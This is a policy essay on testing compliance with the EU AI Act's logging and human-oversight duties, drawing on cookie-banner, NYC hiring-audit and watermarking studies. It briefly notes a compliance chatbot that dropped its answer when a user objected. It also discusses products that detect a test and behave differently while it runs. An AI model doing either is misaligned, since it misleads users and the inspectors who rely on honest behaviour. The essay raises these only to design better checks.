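Small companies may turn to free online tools for help with the EU AI Act. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them. Ten covered whether a system is high-risk, but only four covered the record-keeping duty in Article 12, and no more than five covered human oversight.

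The researchers then described six imaginary AI systems to eight of the tools that use questionnaires. On average, 65% of the sentences in the resulting reports contained a hedge such as "may", with averages for individual tools ranging from 34% to 92%. Some hedging is appropriate, since a questionnaire can't establish every relevant fact. A chatbot in the study classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected.

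Tao and colleagues conclude that the tools are suitable only for early orientation and may create "a false sense of compliance". Paid products may well be better, but a small firm could use most of these checkers without learning that its system needs an event log.

A well-documented system can also break the rules. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes a generator that produced 3,500 marketing texts a day. The documentation identified the generator as generative AI, but the texts carried none of the machine-readable marks that Article 50 requires. Anyone who read only the documentation would have missed the fault. This is only one system, and the paper uses it to promote its own auditing method.

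### Fewer organisations, with room to argue

Authorities have fewer organisations to watch than under the cookie rules, so they can reach a larger share of them. Suppose 20,000 deployers broke the rules and authorities opened 287 cases in six years, the number of cookie cases in the noyb database. About 1.4% of these deployers would face a case, seven times the rough estimate for owners of failing banners. That would improve deterrence, but most offenders would still never face a case. There may also be fewer than 287 cases, because inspections of employers are slower.

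Narrower rules give companies more room to argue that they aren't covered. Under Article 6, a provider can conclude that a system on the Annex III list isn't high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people, so a tool that ranks applicants should rarely qualify. A supplier might still claim that its product only reformats CVs.

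### Few audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 gives employers even more discretion. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

These aren't compliance rates, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. An employer that gives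 the tool's score and the interview equal weight could therefore decide that it has no duties under the law, and an outsider checking its website couldn't distinguish it from an employer that had ignored the law.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published by November 2024. They found 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. The law requires a new audit every year, but they found only 13 successors from 2024 to the 25 reports from 2023, though some employers may have stopped using the tool.

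The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

However, 83% of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the tool in the example also assessed 20 people of unknown sex. If they were all women and it rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 120, or 33%, and their ratio would be 0.67. If they were all women and it selected them all, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios would be below 0.8. The share falls to 28% if the unknown applicants belonged to each group in the same proportions as the other applicants.

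The law also allows an audit to combine data from several employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that the city's example appears to merge all the data, which can hide differences between employers and jobs. Suppose one employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and another's selects 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.6 for women at the first employer and 0.6 for men at the second. In the combined data, the tools select 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity.

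Another 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applications. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city agency's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

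The AI Act should do better than New York's law because its maximum fines are far higher than New York's $1,500 per violation per day, and it leaves employers less freedom to decide whether the rules apply to them. But an authority with too few experts could easily repeat the mistake of approving documents without examining the tool they describe.

### Marks on AI-generated content

The evidence from Article 50 is more encouraging. Since 2 August 2026, providers of generative AI have had to mark its output in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to European Parliament Research.

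*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) measured a baseline across 50 image generators. Nineteen (38%) marked their images, although five of those marked only some. Eight of the ten generators from companies that ran their own models did so, compared with 11 of the other 40. Many of those 40 were small apps built on another company's model, and they didn't automatically get its watermark.

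Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular tools on 21 September 2026 for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). Fifteen (88%) carried a machine-readable signal.

The increase from 38% to 88% is weak evidence of the law's effect. Five of the ten tools, from Adobe, Google, OpenAI, Runway and xAI, were also in the earlier study and already marked their images then. The fairer comparison is with the eight out of ten companies that ran their own models. The transition period for older systems was also still running. The two studies do show that large, visible companies can reach a high rate when the method is available and marking is little burden to them. The later test largely left out the small apps, which accounted for most of the failures in 2025.

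Marks also get lost after a file leaves the generator. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded the 17 files to social media, and the platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads. The rate ranged from 41% on X to 82% on Instagram. The platforms' processing removed most of the original signals, except for watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's tools could still detect. In a separate sample of public posts, platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified.

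The platforms weren't necessarily breaking the AI Act, because their labelling falls under the Digital Services Act, which lists it as one possible way to reduce risks. But the result resembles what happened when users withdrew consent. The website had the correct consent status, but the next company didn't.

Official instructions for marking AI output came late. The Commission approved a code of practice on 8 July and published guidelines on 20 July, according to *Watermarking* (2026). The code commits signatories to provide detectors as well as marks, and about 190 organisations had signed it by August. But on 2 December, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* that large AI companies were struggling to let the public check whether a text came from their tools.

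### Was consent simply a poor rule?

A critic could accept all the figures about banners and still argue that consent platforms failed because lawmakers gave visitors an impossible task. Nobody can sensibly judge hundreds of advertising companies on every website they visit, and even with a perfect banner, most people would click whatever made it disappear. On this view, we can't use the platforms' record to predict how products that serve a better rule will perform.

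The critic is probably right about the visitors. Li and colleagues list the validity of consent among the common concerns about the GDPR, and they argue that a law's effectiveness involves much more than compliance. But the compliance studies measured whether banners had a fair reject option and whether sites obeyed a refusal, not whether visitors chose wisely. A site owner can meet both standards even if visitors understand nothing about advertising.

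A poor rule could still have reduced compliance indirectly. Owners who thought consent was pointless may have felt little guilt about ignoring it, and regulators may have preferred to pursue other cases. If so, compliance with logging rules should be better, because engineers and lawyers can see what a log is for. Human review has less of this advantage. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through, so approving one AI action after another may be another task that people can't do well. In that case, even an employer that met every oversight duty might give applicants little protection.

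The comparison also relies heavily on one unusual market, in which many website owners earned money directly from the tracking they were supposed to let people refuse. New York's law and the duty to mark content are two more cases, but their results differ. Employers in New York published very little, while the large AI companies mostly marked their images. A fourth case is more like the cookie market. Tao and colleagues cite research showing that automated privacy policy generators can produce texts that don't match what an app does.

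Four cases are still a small sample. All of them concern digital technology, and researchers may be more likely to study rules they suspect are failing. The forecasts below are therefore less certain than the cookie figures alone would suggest.

### Six forecasts

Each percentage in the table is a judgement of how likely the forecast is to prove correct if someone suitably tests it by the end of 2030. "Audit" here means a study of at least 50 deployers by researchers or an authority with access to real decisions as well as documents.

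| Subject | Forecast | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall compliance | In the first audit, fewer than 30% of deployers meet every logging and oversight duty that applies to them | 75% | 30% or more meet them all |
| Logging and review | More deployers pass on keeping logs than on giving reviewers the time and authority to intervene | 85% | At least as many pass on review |
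| Documents and behaviour | The share of deployers with complete documents is at least 25 percentage points higher than the share whose logs match a sample of real decisions | 75% | The gap is smaller |
| Differences between vendors | In the first test of ten or more logging products on default settings, at least three record every decision and keep it for six months, and at least three don't | 70% | Fewer than three fall on either side |
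| Bundling | By the end of 2029, most deployers get their event logs from the supplier of the AI system or the company that hosts the model | 70% | A survey finds that most use a separate logging product |
| Improvement | The largest one-year rise in compliance follows a penalty against a well-known company or a change to a widely used product | 60% | The largest rise follows only a deadline or new guidance |

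The forecast for overall compliance starts from the 15% of banners that passed in 2024. The usefulness of logs, the checks before sale and the smaller number of organisations all raise it. The duty to give reviewers real authority, which is probably the hardest to meet, lowers it. If the six duties are independent, as the earlier calculation assumed, about 82% of employers would have to meet each duty for 30% to meet them all. That rate is possible for log storage but seems optimistic for human review.

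The forecast on logging and review is based on what each offers the buyer. The main risk to the forecast is a lenient test that any employer can pass by having an override button on the screen, so the table specifies the reviewer's time and authority.

Websites nearly always recorded a refusal correctly, but most set tracking cookies anyway. A threshold of 25 points allows for a much smaller gap among employers, who have their own uses for accurate logs. The New York case supports the forecast less directly, because the overlooked problems there were in the published documents, but it suggests that an authority can approve documents that contain little information about the tool. If the first auditors never compare logs with decisions, the forecast will remain untested.

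The forecast about vendors is based on the consent platforms compared earlier, whose pass rates ranged from 4% to 65%, and on the compliance checkers, only a third of which covered record-keeping. Logging products also come from different trades, which have different reasons to keep records. Confidence in the forecast is not higher mainly because a harmonised standard could narrow the differences if it arrives early enough for vendors to change their defaults.

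Bundling is likely because the company that runs a model already handles the data a log needs. Employers in New York also seem to have relied on shared work. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies had posted audits with many identical results, all apparently for tools from the hiring software company HireVue. However, image-generation apps that used another company's model often lacked the watermark that the model's developer applied to its own images. A supplier may similarly offer a log that many of its customers never receive or switch on.

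The last forecast is the least certain, because the evidence conflicts. Reject options spread in France after CNIL fined Google and Meta, while guidance and a deadline had produced no comparable rise. In New York, where Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action, about half of the 2023 audit reports had no visible successor. But Anthropic began to watermark its text when the marking duty took effect, before anyone was fined. Deadlines may be enough for a few large AI companies that regulators already watch closely. Most employers that use high-risk AI will attract much less attention, so they will probably tend to wait until someone is fined, as French website owners did.

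## Rules that let outsiders test compliance

Researchers could test cookie banners without anyone's permission, but outsiders can't see an employer's event log unless the law gives them access. So far, the AI Act gives access only to authorities. A technical standard could supply part of what outsiders need to test logs and human review, but the rest would require legislation.

### How crawlers made banners measurable

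To find a banner, a crawler opens the page in a browser and searches it. Many crawlers start with the names that identify banners in a page's code, which maintainers of cookie-blocking browser extensions publish in lists. Others look for an element that sits on top of the rest of the page, or for words such as "cookies". Nouwens and colleagues cite two teams that combined such methods and checked the results by hand on 1,000 sites. Their crawlers were right 96.5% and 99% of the time.

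Checking a banner's buttons is harder. When the tool that Dimova and colleagues used reports that a reject option is missing, it is right 91.5% of the time, but it finds only 65.2% of the banners that lack one. A regulator could use it to choose sites to investigate, but couldn't assume that the sites it doesn't flag are compliant.

These tools spread beyond the teams that built them. Nouwens and colleagues turned theirs into consent-observatory.eu, a web service that crawls sites for journalists, regulators and others who lack the technical skills. They report that data protection authorities have used academic banner studies to decide where to spend their limited resources and to justify their reading of the law. Authorities also have their own scanners. Since 2019, the European Data Protection Supervisor has offered a free program that records a website's cookies and traffic. The European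 Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities cooperate, released a website auditing tool in January 2024. Website owners can run both on their own sites before anyone complains.

Dimova and colleagues used web archives to test 2018 cookie banners years later. Nobody archives an employer's event logs, and the employer may delete them after six months, so outsiders who get access late may find nothing to test.

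### A required list of events

Before anyone can test a log, somebody has to define what belongs in it. Article 12 leaves most of that to the provider, and the logging standard is still unfinished. The act also allows for "common specifications", technical rules that the European Commission can adopt itself if a standard is late or inadequate. For a system that ranks job applications, either document could require a record each time:

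- the system receives an application, including one it discards or can't read
- the system produces a score, with the model version, the settings and the cut-off in force
- the system calls another company's service and gets a reply, or gets none
- a reviewer opens a case, approves it, overrides it or reverses an earlier decision
- the employer sends the applicant a decision
- logging stops or restarts, or someone deletes records.

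Records would use the same field names in every product, so one program could read them all. Cookie banners lacked this uniformity, and Dimova and colleagues had to add machine translation to their crawler to cover the main languages of 30 countries.

The format could also number the events within each case. If record 5 follows record 3, anyone reading the log can see that one is missing. But a component that was never connected to the log doesn't use up any numbers, so its missing events would leave no gap, and finding them requires a test.

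### A public set of tests

A conformance test gives a product a known input and compares the result with what the specification requires. Browser makers have tested their browsers this way for years. They share a public collection of more than a million tests, called web-platform-tests, and a public website shows which ones each browser passes.

A similar collection of tests for logging products would focus on awkward cases, such as an unreadable CV, an approval that a recruiter reverses an hour later, a supplier that doesn't answer or a switch to a backup model. It would list the records that should appear in each case. Vendors could run the tests before every release, employers could run them after installation, and researchers could run them on competing products and publish the results.

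Publishing test results for each vendor would help buyers, who can't judge a log from a sales demonstration. Website owners who bought a consent platform in 2018 had no published pass rates, although vendors differed widely. Each result should include the product's version and settings, because a tool that records everything in testing may keep only a sample by default.

These tests would cover the product but not how a particular employer has installed it, so an inspector would also have to test the installed system.

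### Sixty planted events

Suppose an inspector sends an employer 60 invented applications through its normal online form over two weeks, and notes the time and content of each. The inspector then requests the log for those two weeks and checks that all 60 appear in it.

If the log drops 5% of events at random, each application has a 95% chance of being in it. The chance that all 60 are there is 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 5%. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore:

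1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The same formula shows how much larger the test must be to find rarer faults.

| Share of events the log drops | Chance of a gap among 60 events | Chance of a gap among 300 events |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% |

Sixty events are enough to expose careless logging. If all 60 appear in the log, the inspector can be 95% confident that it drops fewer than about 5% of similar events. A good product is unlikely to fail, since a log that loses one event in a thousand would pass 94% of the time.

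The words "like them" matter because gaps in logs are rarely random. The backup model described earlier made 1% of an employer's decisions and logged none of them. If it takes over only when the main model is overloaded, 60 applications sent on quiet afternoons would never reach it, and the log would look complete.

The inspector should therefore plan the events by type, for example ten each of six types, including some that force the system to use its backup. One event is enough to reveal a component that never logs. This plan is weaker at detecting random losses within a single type, because ten events have only a 40% chance of revealing a 5% loss. That weakness seems acceptable because random losses leave most of the records in place, while an unconnected component can leave every decision of one kind unrecorded.

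EU product safety law already lets market surveillance authorities obtain product samples under a cover identity. It is less clear whether this allows them to send invented applications to an employer, so national law or guidance should settle the point before the first inspections. At three minutes per application, the test would also take the employer's reviewers three hours.

### Planted errors for reviewers

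Airports already test human reviewers in a similar way. Software inserts a fake image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener notices it, and then notifies the screener that the image was a test.

For a recruiter, a planted error would be a case in which the AI system appears to make a plainly wrong recommendation, such as rejecting a nurse for lacking a licence listed on the first page of the CV. Suppose an inspector hides ten such cases among 1,000 real ones, which is a week's work at 200 a day, and passes anyone who catches at least five. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of errors would pass 99% of the time, and one who catches 20% would pass 3% of the time. Ten cases are therefore enough to distinguish attentive reviewers from inattentive ones, but not to rank two fairly good ones.

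The errors used to test reviewers have to be rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A test in which every second recommendation was wrong would make reviewers look better than they are in daily work.

The inspector also has to count overrides of correct recommendations. Someone who overrides eight of the ten planted errors does not appear careful if they also override 70 of 100 correct recommendations. In the Italian and German hiring experiment, professionals often rejected the system's advice without removing its bias, so override rates alone were misleading.

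The software must hold back planted cases so that no invented applicant gets a letter and no real applicant loses a place. A poor result may also reflect the workload more than the person. If an employer gives its recruiters ten seconds per case, most of them will fail. Inspectors should publish the result for the employer as a whole, together with the number of cases per hour, and withhold individual scores from managers. Member states could write such protection into law, because Article 2 of the AI Act lets them adopt rules that give workers more protection when employers use AI.

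### Access for inspectors and researchers

Inspectors can already demand a provider's logs with a reasoned request under Article 21. The consolidated text from Osborne Clarke shows that a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there with a mandate to hand over the logs, so having no EU office doesn't exempt it.

Article 21 doesn't mention deployers, though, and an employer may hold the only complete log. Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with the authorities, whose general powers probably extend to an employer's logs, but an employer's lawyers could dispute how far those powers reach. Legislators could settle this by giving authorities access, within a fixed number of days, to any log that the act requires someone to keep. A request should also suspend deletion, because otherwise an employer could prolong a dispute until it could lawfully delete the records.

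The act gives independent researchers no access, but the EU's Digital Services Act gives them access to data from the largest online platforms and search engines. Under its Article 40, a national authority vets researchers, who must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. A platform can object in order to protect its trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide what the researchers need. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025, so there is little experience with them yet.

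In a more modest version for high-risk AI, an authority that had inspected 50 employers could give vetted researchers the logs, with names removed, and the list of planted events. University teams produced most of what is known about consent banners, and some found faults that no regulator had looked for. The new AI authorities, many of which still have no staff, could benefit from the same help.

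### One signal instead of a banner on every site

Each website asks its visitors for cookie consent on a screen of its own design. A browser could instead send one answer to every site, and engineers have tried to build this three times. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, explain why the first two attempts failed. The Platform for Privacy Preferences let websites describe their data practices in a format that browsers could read, but nobody enforced it and few sites adopted it. Do Not Track, a signal proposed in 2009, relied on the industry to regulate itself. Every major browser supported it, but it never had legal force, according to *SoK: Advances and Open Problems in Web Tracking* (2025).

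The third attempt, Global Privacy Control, adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to every request the browser sends. The line is a signal not to sell or share the visitor's data, and businesses covered by California's privacy law must obey it. A 2022 settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora established that ignoring the signal breaks that law. The attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought cases over the signal.

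California is extending the system. Its Opt Me Out Act will require the browsers it covers to include a built-in opt-out from 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California’s Browser Opt-Out Law Puts Website Tracking Controls to the Test* (2026). On 4 December 2026, the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy (2026), proposed rules that would recognise Global Privacy Control by name and require businesses to obey an opt-out signal before loading the trackers used to sell or share data. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

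The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) would also have businesses display whether they have processed the signal, for example with the words "Opt-Out Request Honored". An outsider could then send the signal, read the message and check whether the site's traffic agrees with it. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025), which used another team's public crawler to study US banks, found six websites that displayed such a message although the testing software detected no sign that they supported the signal.

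A common signal lets researchers run the same test on every site, which has made violations easy to find, though regulators still have to pursue them. In tests run from California in 2025, *One String to Rule Them All* compared pages from 7,896 sites loaded with and without the signal, and found that it only slightly reduced the advertising content that loaded. Loading an advert isn't in itself a breach, but earlier studies cited in the paper also suggest poor compliance. About half of publishers failed to set the advertising industry's older consent record to "opted out" when they received the signal, and only 15% set the newer one correctly. Kochar and colleagues describe compliance as improving steadily but slowly.

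Europe has come close to having a signal of its own. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law separate from the AI Act amendment of July 2026. Its Article 88b would have required websites to accept a choice that visitors set once in their browser. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) called this one of the few parts of the package that would simplify anything for consumers.

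The member states dropped the article from the Council's draft of 18 June 2026. noyb blames Google and several governments, including those of Germany and France. PPC Land's *EU Council Drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* also assigns Google a central role. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the German and French governments warned of damage to the European economy. In September, 19 civil society groups, businesses and academics asked legislators to keep the article, according to MLex's *Privacy, consumer groups call for end to cookie banners* (2026).

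The Council agreed its position on 21 October and left out the signal. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Council's text would instead exempt more kinds of cookies from consent and make sites wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Negotiations cannot begin until Parliament, which has received more than 1,000 amendments, agrees its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027. Parliament could still restore Article 88b, but as of early December 2026 no EU law expressly requires websites to accept a browser's answer in place of a banner.

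### An equivalent for AI oversight

Compliance with Global Privacy Control is easy to test because an outsider can send the signal and see how a website responds. Rejected job applicants have no comparable test because they can't connect their rejection to any record.

The closest equivalent would be a decision number that stays with a case in every system and appears in the applicant's letter. Trace Context, a web standard since 2020, already makes this technically possible by attaching an identifier to a request so that each service handling it can log the same number. If the employer's ranking system, the company that hosts the language model and the supplier of the test scores all recorded the decision number, an inspector could compare their logs and find where the records stop.

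A decision number is more useful when AI agents are involved, because they pass work along chains of companies and the user knows only the first. For this reason, Kochar and colleagues want privacy preferences built into the protocols that agents use to communicate. In October 2026, they found that 16 of 22 leading technology and AI companies used one such protocol, the Model Context Protocol, in their own products. Only five used Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another. These protocols could also carry decision numbers, and adding the number to one widely used protocol would reach many suppliers at once.

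Applicants could also use the numbers in their letters to test an employer's log. Suppose a campaign group collected 60 rejection letters from one large employer and asked the authority to look up each number. If the log had lost 5% of its decisions at random, the group would have a 95% chance of finding a gap, the same as the inspector with invented applications. An applicant whose letter had no number would immediately know something was wrong. The numbers would bring back mass complaints, which private logs otherwise rule out. People who send in their letters aren't a random sample, but even one missing record is a fault, regardless of who finds it.

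A decision number is less useful for testing human review. A company either follows an instruction not to sell someone's data or doesn't, but a proper review depends on time and judgement, and a record could have the right number even if the reviewer spent two seconds on the case before clicking. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them would remain the better test.

### Trade secrets, personal data, cheating and cost

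Companies will object that their logs reveal how their products work. This is a real risk, because someone who submitted thousands of invented CVs, changing one qualification at a time, could work out how much weight the system gives each one. Sixty applications reveal far less, and a published pass rate reveals nothing about the scoring. Article 21 also requires authorities to keep what they obtain confidential. Researchers with repeated access pose a greater risk. The rule in the Digital Services Act is a sensible model for them, because it lets a company object to one form of access but requires it to offer another.

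Personal data is only a limited obstacle to outside testing. If the applicants in planted events are invented, the only real people in the log are the reviewers, and codes can replace their names. Comparing logs with real decisions is more intrusive, and the GDPR applies to it in full, but an authority could draw a small sample itself and remove the names before anyone else sees it. The required log format can also limit what companies store. Instead of a copy of each CV, a record could hold its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. An inspector could then check whether the CV on file is the one the system scored, but couldn't recover an earlier version from the hash.

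Vendors might tune their products to the tests, which does no harm if it means recording every event on the public list. The danger is that a product could detect a test and behave differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this, using software that detected the laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution only while it lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University measured two models on the road and found nitrogen oxide emissions up to 35 times the US limit, and the company admitted the deception in 2015. Testers can run the equivalent of a road test on AI logs by submitting an invented application through the normal form, with details that appear in no public test.

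The amount of work for small firms depends on who runs the tests. A vendor can run the public test set once for all its customers, and a small employer could check its own installation with 60 invented applications in about five hours, at five minutes each. The AI Act already lets smaller providers run a simpler quality management system, as long as the level of protection stays the same. California goes further and applies its privacy law only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as $25 million in yearly revenue. A similar threshold would suit a rule on publishing results but not a rule on logging, because an applicant rejected by a small firm needs the record as much as one rejected by a large firm.

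Planted errors don't work at small firms. If a firm receives 40 real applications a year, ten planted ones would make up a fifth of what the reviewer sees, far too many to measure ordinary attention. An inspector would learn more by testing the product the firm bought and asking how much time it sets aside for each case.

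## Duties for vendors and independence for auditors

Even if a public test shows that a logging product loses records, the employer that bought it is usually responsible for the loss under current law. Website owners have been in the same position with consent platforms. Lawmakers could give vendors duties of their own and make sure that auditors don't depend for their income on the employers they check.

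### Why consent vendors mostly escaped

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data for the controller, following its instructions. Authorities can fine processors for failures such as poor security, but the controller is the one that needs valid consent. The advertising industry's framework classes consent platforms as processors. Santos, Nouwens and colleagues (2021), in *Consent Management Platforms under the GDPR*, described this as the prevailing view and noted that no court had yet examined it.

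*Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* explains that each controller needs its own legal basis, and that consent is valid only if the visitor learns who the controller is. Advertising companies therefore need a platform to show visitors their names. The vendor that supplies the consent screen usually doesn't count as one of these controllers.

Legal action also tends to target the website's operator. In December 2021, a court in Wiesbaden ordered a German university to stop using the consent platform Cookiebot because its banner sent visitors' IP addresses to servers run by an American company. The order didn't apply to Cookiebot's vendor, and a higher court lifted it a month later because the case wasn't urgent.

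### When a processor decides too much

Under the GDPR, a company's role depends on what it does, regardless of the role named in its contract. Under Article 28(10), a processor that starts to decide the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller. Santos and colleagues installed banners from Quantcast and OneTrust on an empty website and identified four activities that could make a vendor a controller.

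Quantcast's tracking cookie is the clearest example. One script displayed the consent banner and loaded an invisible image that set the cookie, so website owners couldn't install the banner without the cookie. Quantcast used the cookie for its own audience measurement, a purpose no website owner had specified.

The second activity is sorting trackers. OneTrust's CookiePro took each tracker's category from OneTrust's database without asking the website owner to confirm it, though owners could correct it afterwards. The third is choosing who receives data, which European guidelines reserve for controllers. When the researchers clicked "Accept" on CookiePro's free banner, the consent string recorded consent for 631 companies and legitimate interest for 261, although the website was empty.

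The fourth activity is steering visitors through the banner's design. A processor may choose practical details, but Santos and colleagues argue that no vendor needs a manipulative screen to collect consent, and that such a screen influences which purposes visitors accept. They draw on a 2018 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held the Jehovah's Witnesses community jointly responsible for notes its members took while preaching door to door. The community had organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching, and was responsible whether or not it could read the notes.

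The argument from design is the weakest because every template has some design, the owner can often change it, and the researchers expect courts to reach different conclusions from case to case. The argument from the tracking cookie is much harder to dispute.

A vendor that counted as a controller would need its own legal basis and have to tell visitors who it was. The same reasoning applies to oversight products. A company that only stores an employer's logs is a processor, but if it trains its own software on the CVs in those logs, it is pursuing its own purpose.

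Santos and colleagues also proposed adding a description of the banner's design to the consent string, so that an authority could use software to check whether the visitor had a fair choice. A review log could similarly record which version of the screen the recruiter saw.

### The case against IAB Europe

In its February 2022 decision, the Belgian authority considered a similar argument against IAB Europe, the trade association that writes the framework's rules, and held it jointly responsible for the consent string and for the advertising that followed. IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court, part of the Brussels Court of Appeal, which referred questions to the Court of Justice.

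In case C-604/22, decided on 7 March 2024, the Court of Justice confirmed that the string can be personal data. IAB Europe couldn't identify anyone directly from it, but Lewis Silkin (2025), a law firm, explains that it was enough that the association could request linked data from its members. The Court also found that IAB Europe was a joint controller because its standard gave it a decisive role in setting the purposes and means of processing. Hogan Lovells notes that this responsibility ends once the string records the visitor's preferences, unless IAB Europe also helps determine the purposes or means of processing for later advertising.

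On 14 May 2025, the Market Court annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds, then decided the case itself and confirmed the €250,000 fine. Both sides welcomed the result. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) stresses that the court endorsed the authority's reasoning. IAB Europe (2025) emphasises the annulment and the court's refusal to hold it responsible for its members' advertising. The ruling concerned version 2.0 of the framework, which the industry had already replaced.

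In a second ruling, on 7 January 2026, the Market Court annulled the authority's 2023 approval of IAB Europe's plan for correcting the framework. Several measures in the plan had assumed that the association was also responsible for later processing. PPC Land reports that the authority must reassess the plan within narrower limits. The authority had not yet issued a new decision when Secure Privacy described the ruling, so it was still unsettled what the association had to change, although almost four years of litigation had established who was responsible for the string.

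The courts didn't decide what role consent vendors have. The 2022 decision had also described consent platforms as joint controllers, but no vendor was a party to the case. The courts' reasoning still supports Santos and colleagues' argument, since an organisation can be a joint controller without access to the data. It also suggests that a vendor might share responsibility for recording a choice made on a misleading screen, but probably not for what advertisers do with the data afterwards.

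### Buyers who relied on a vendor

California's privacy agency has twice fined companies whose purchased consent tools failed. In March 2025, it fined the carmaker Honda $632,500. Honda's website used OneTrust's cookie tool, which let visitors allow tracking in one step but required two to turn it off. The fine also covered other faults, such as asking for too much personal information from people who wanted to opt out.

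In May 2025, the clothing retailer Todd Snyder agreed to pay $345,178 to settle a case brought by the California Privacy Protection Agency. For 40 days, the cookie banner on its website had disappeared before visitors could use it to opt out. The company blamed its vendor, but the agency replied that the company would have noticed the fault if it had monitored its website. Michael Macko, the agency's head of enforcement, said of consent tools that "the buck stops with the businesses that use them".

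This rule is reasonable for faults that anyone can see on a screen, but it works less well for faults inside the vendor's software. *One String to Rule Them All* notes that the industry body behind the two American consent formats publishes no model code for them. Each vendor therefore writes its own, and a clothing retailer can't reasonably be expected to check it. An employer would have similar trouble noticing that a logging tool loses one record in a hundred, unless somebody ran the conformance tests described earlier.

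### Vendors that promise compliance

The US Federal Trade Commission has acted against a vendor, accessiBe, over its claims about a compliance product. The company said its plug-in used AI to make any website meet standard accessibility guidelines. The commission alleged that the plug-in didn't do this, and that the company had presented paid articles as independent reviews. Under a settlement announced in January 2025, accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million and to stop making such claims without evidence.

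A second case shows why measurable claims are easier to challenge. Workado advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the commission said independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text. The promise that a product "ensures AI Act compliance" is harder to disprove while the standards are unfinished. A rule requiring vendors to state which duties their product covers, and under which settings, would produce specific claims that a court could check.

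European law already prohibits misleading advertising aimed at businesses, but leaves the penalties to member states. The new Product Liability Directive covers software sold after 9 December 2026, but it compensates people for injury, property damage and lost private data, not for discrimination or purely financial loss. A rejected job applicant therefore couldn't use it against the vendor of a faulty log.

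American discrimination law may reach further. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley pursue a claim against Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers. Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs without success. The judge accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if it performed their traditional task of rejecting candidates. That theory applies less well to a company whose software only records decisions.

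### What the AI Act asks of tool suppliers

The AI Act requires a supplier to agree terms in writing only if it supplies the provider of a high-risk system, so a vendor that sells logging software directly to an employer has no duty under the act to make the log complete. The AI Office may publish model terms for the contracts between suppliers and providers, but their use is voluntary.

An oversight product can itself be a high-risk system, because Annex III covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. A tool that uses AI to score how carefully recruiters review each case would probably qualify, and its vendor would have all of a provider's duties. The vendor of a simpler logging tool would have none of those duties, even if the tool lost half the log. Lawmakers could close this gap by extending a few duties to anyone who sells a product specifically for logging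 or oversight of high-risk AI.

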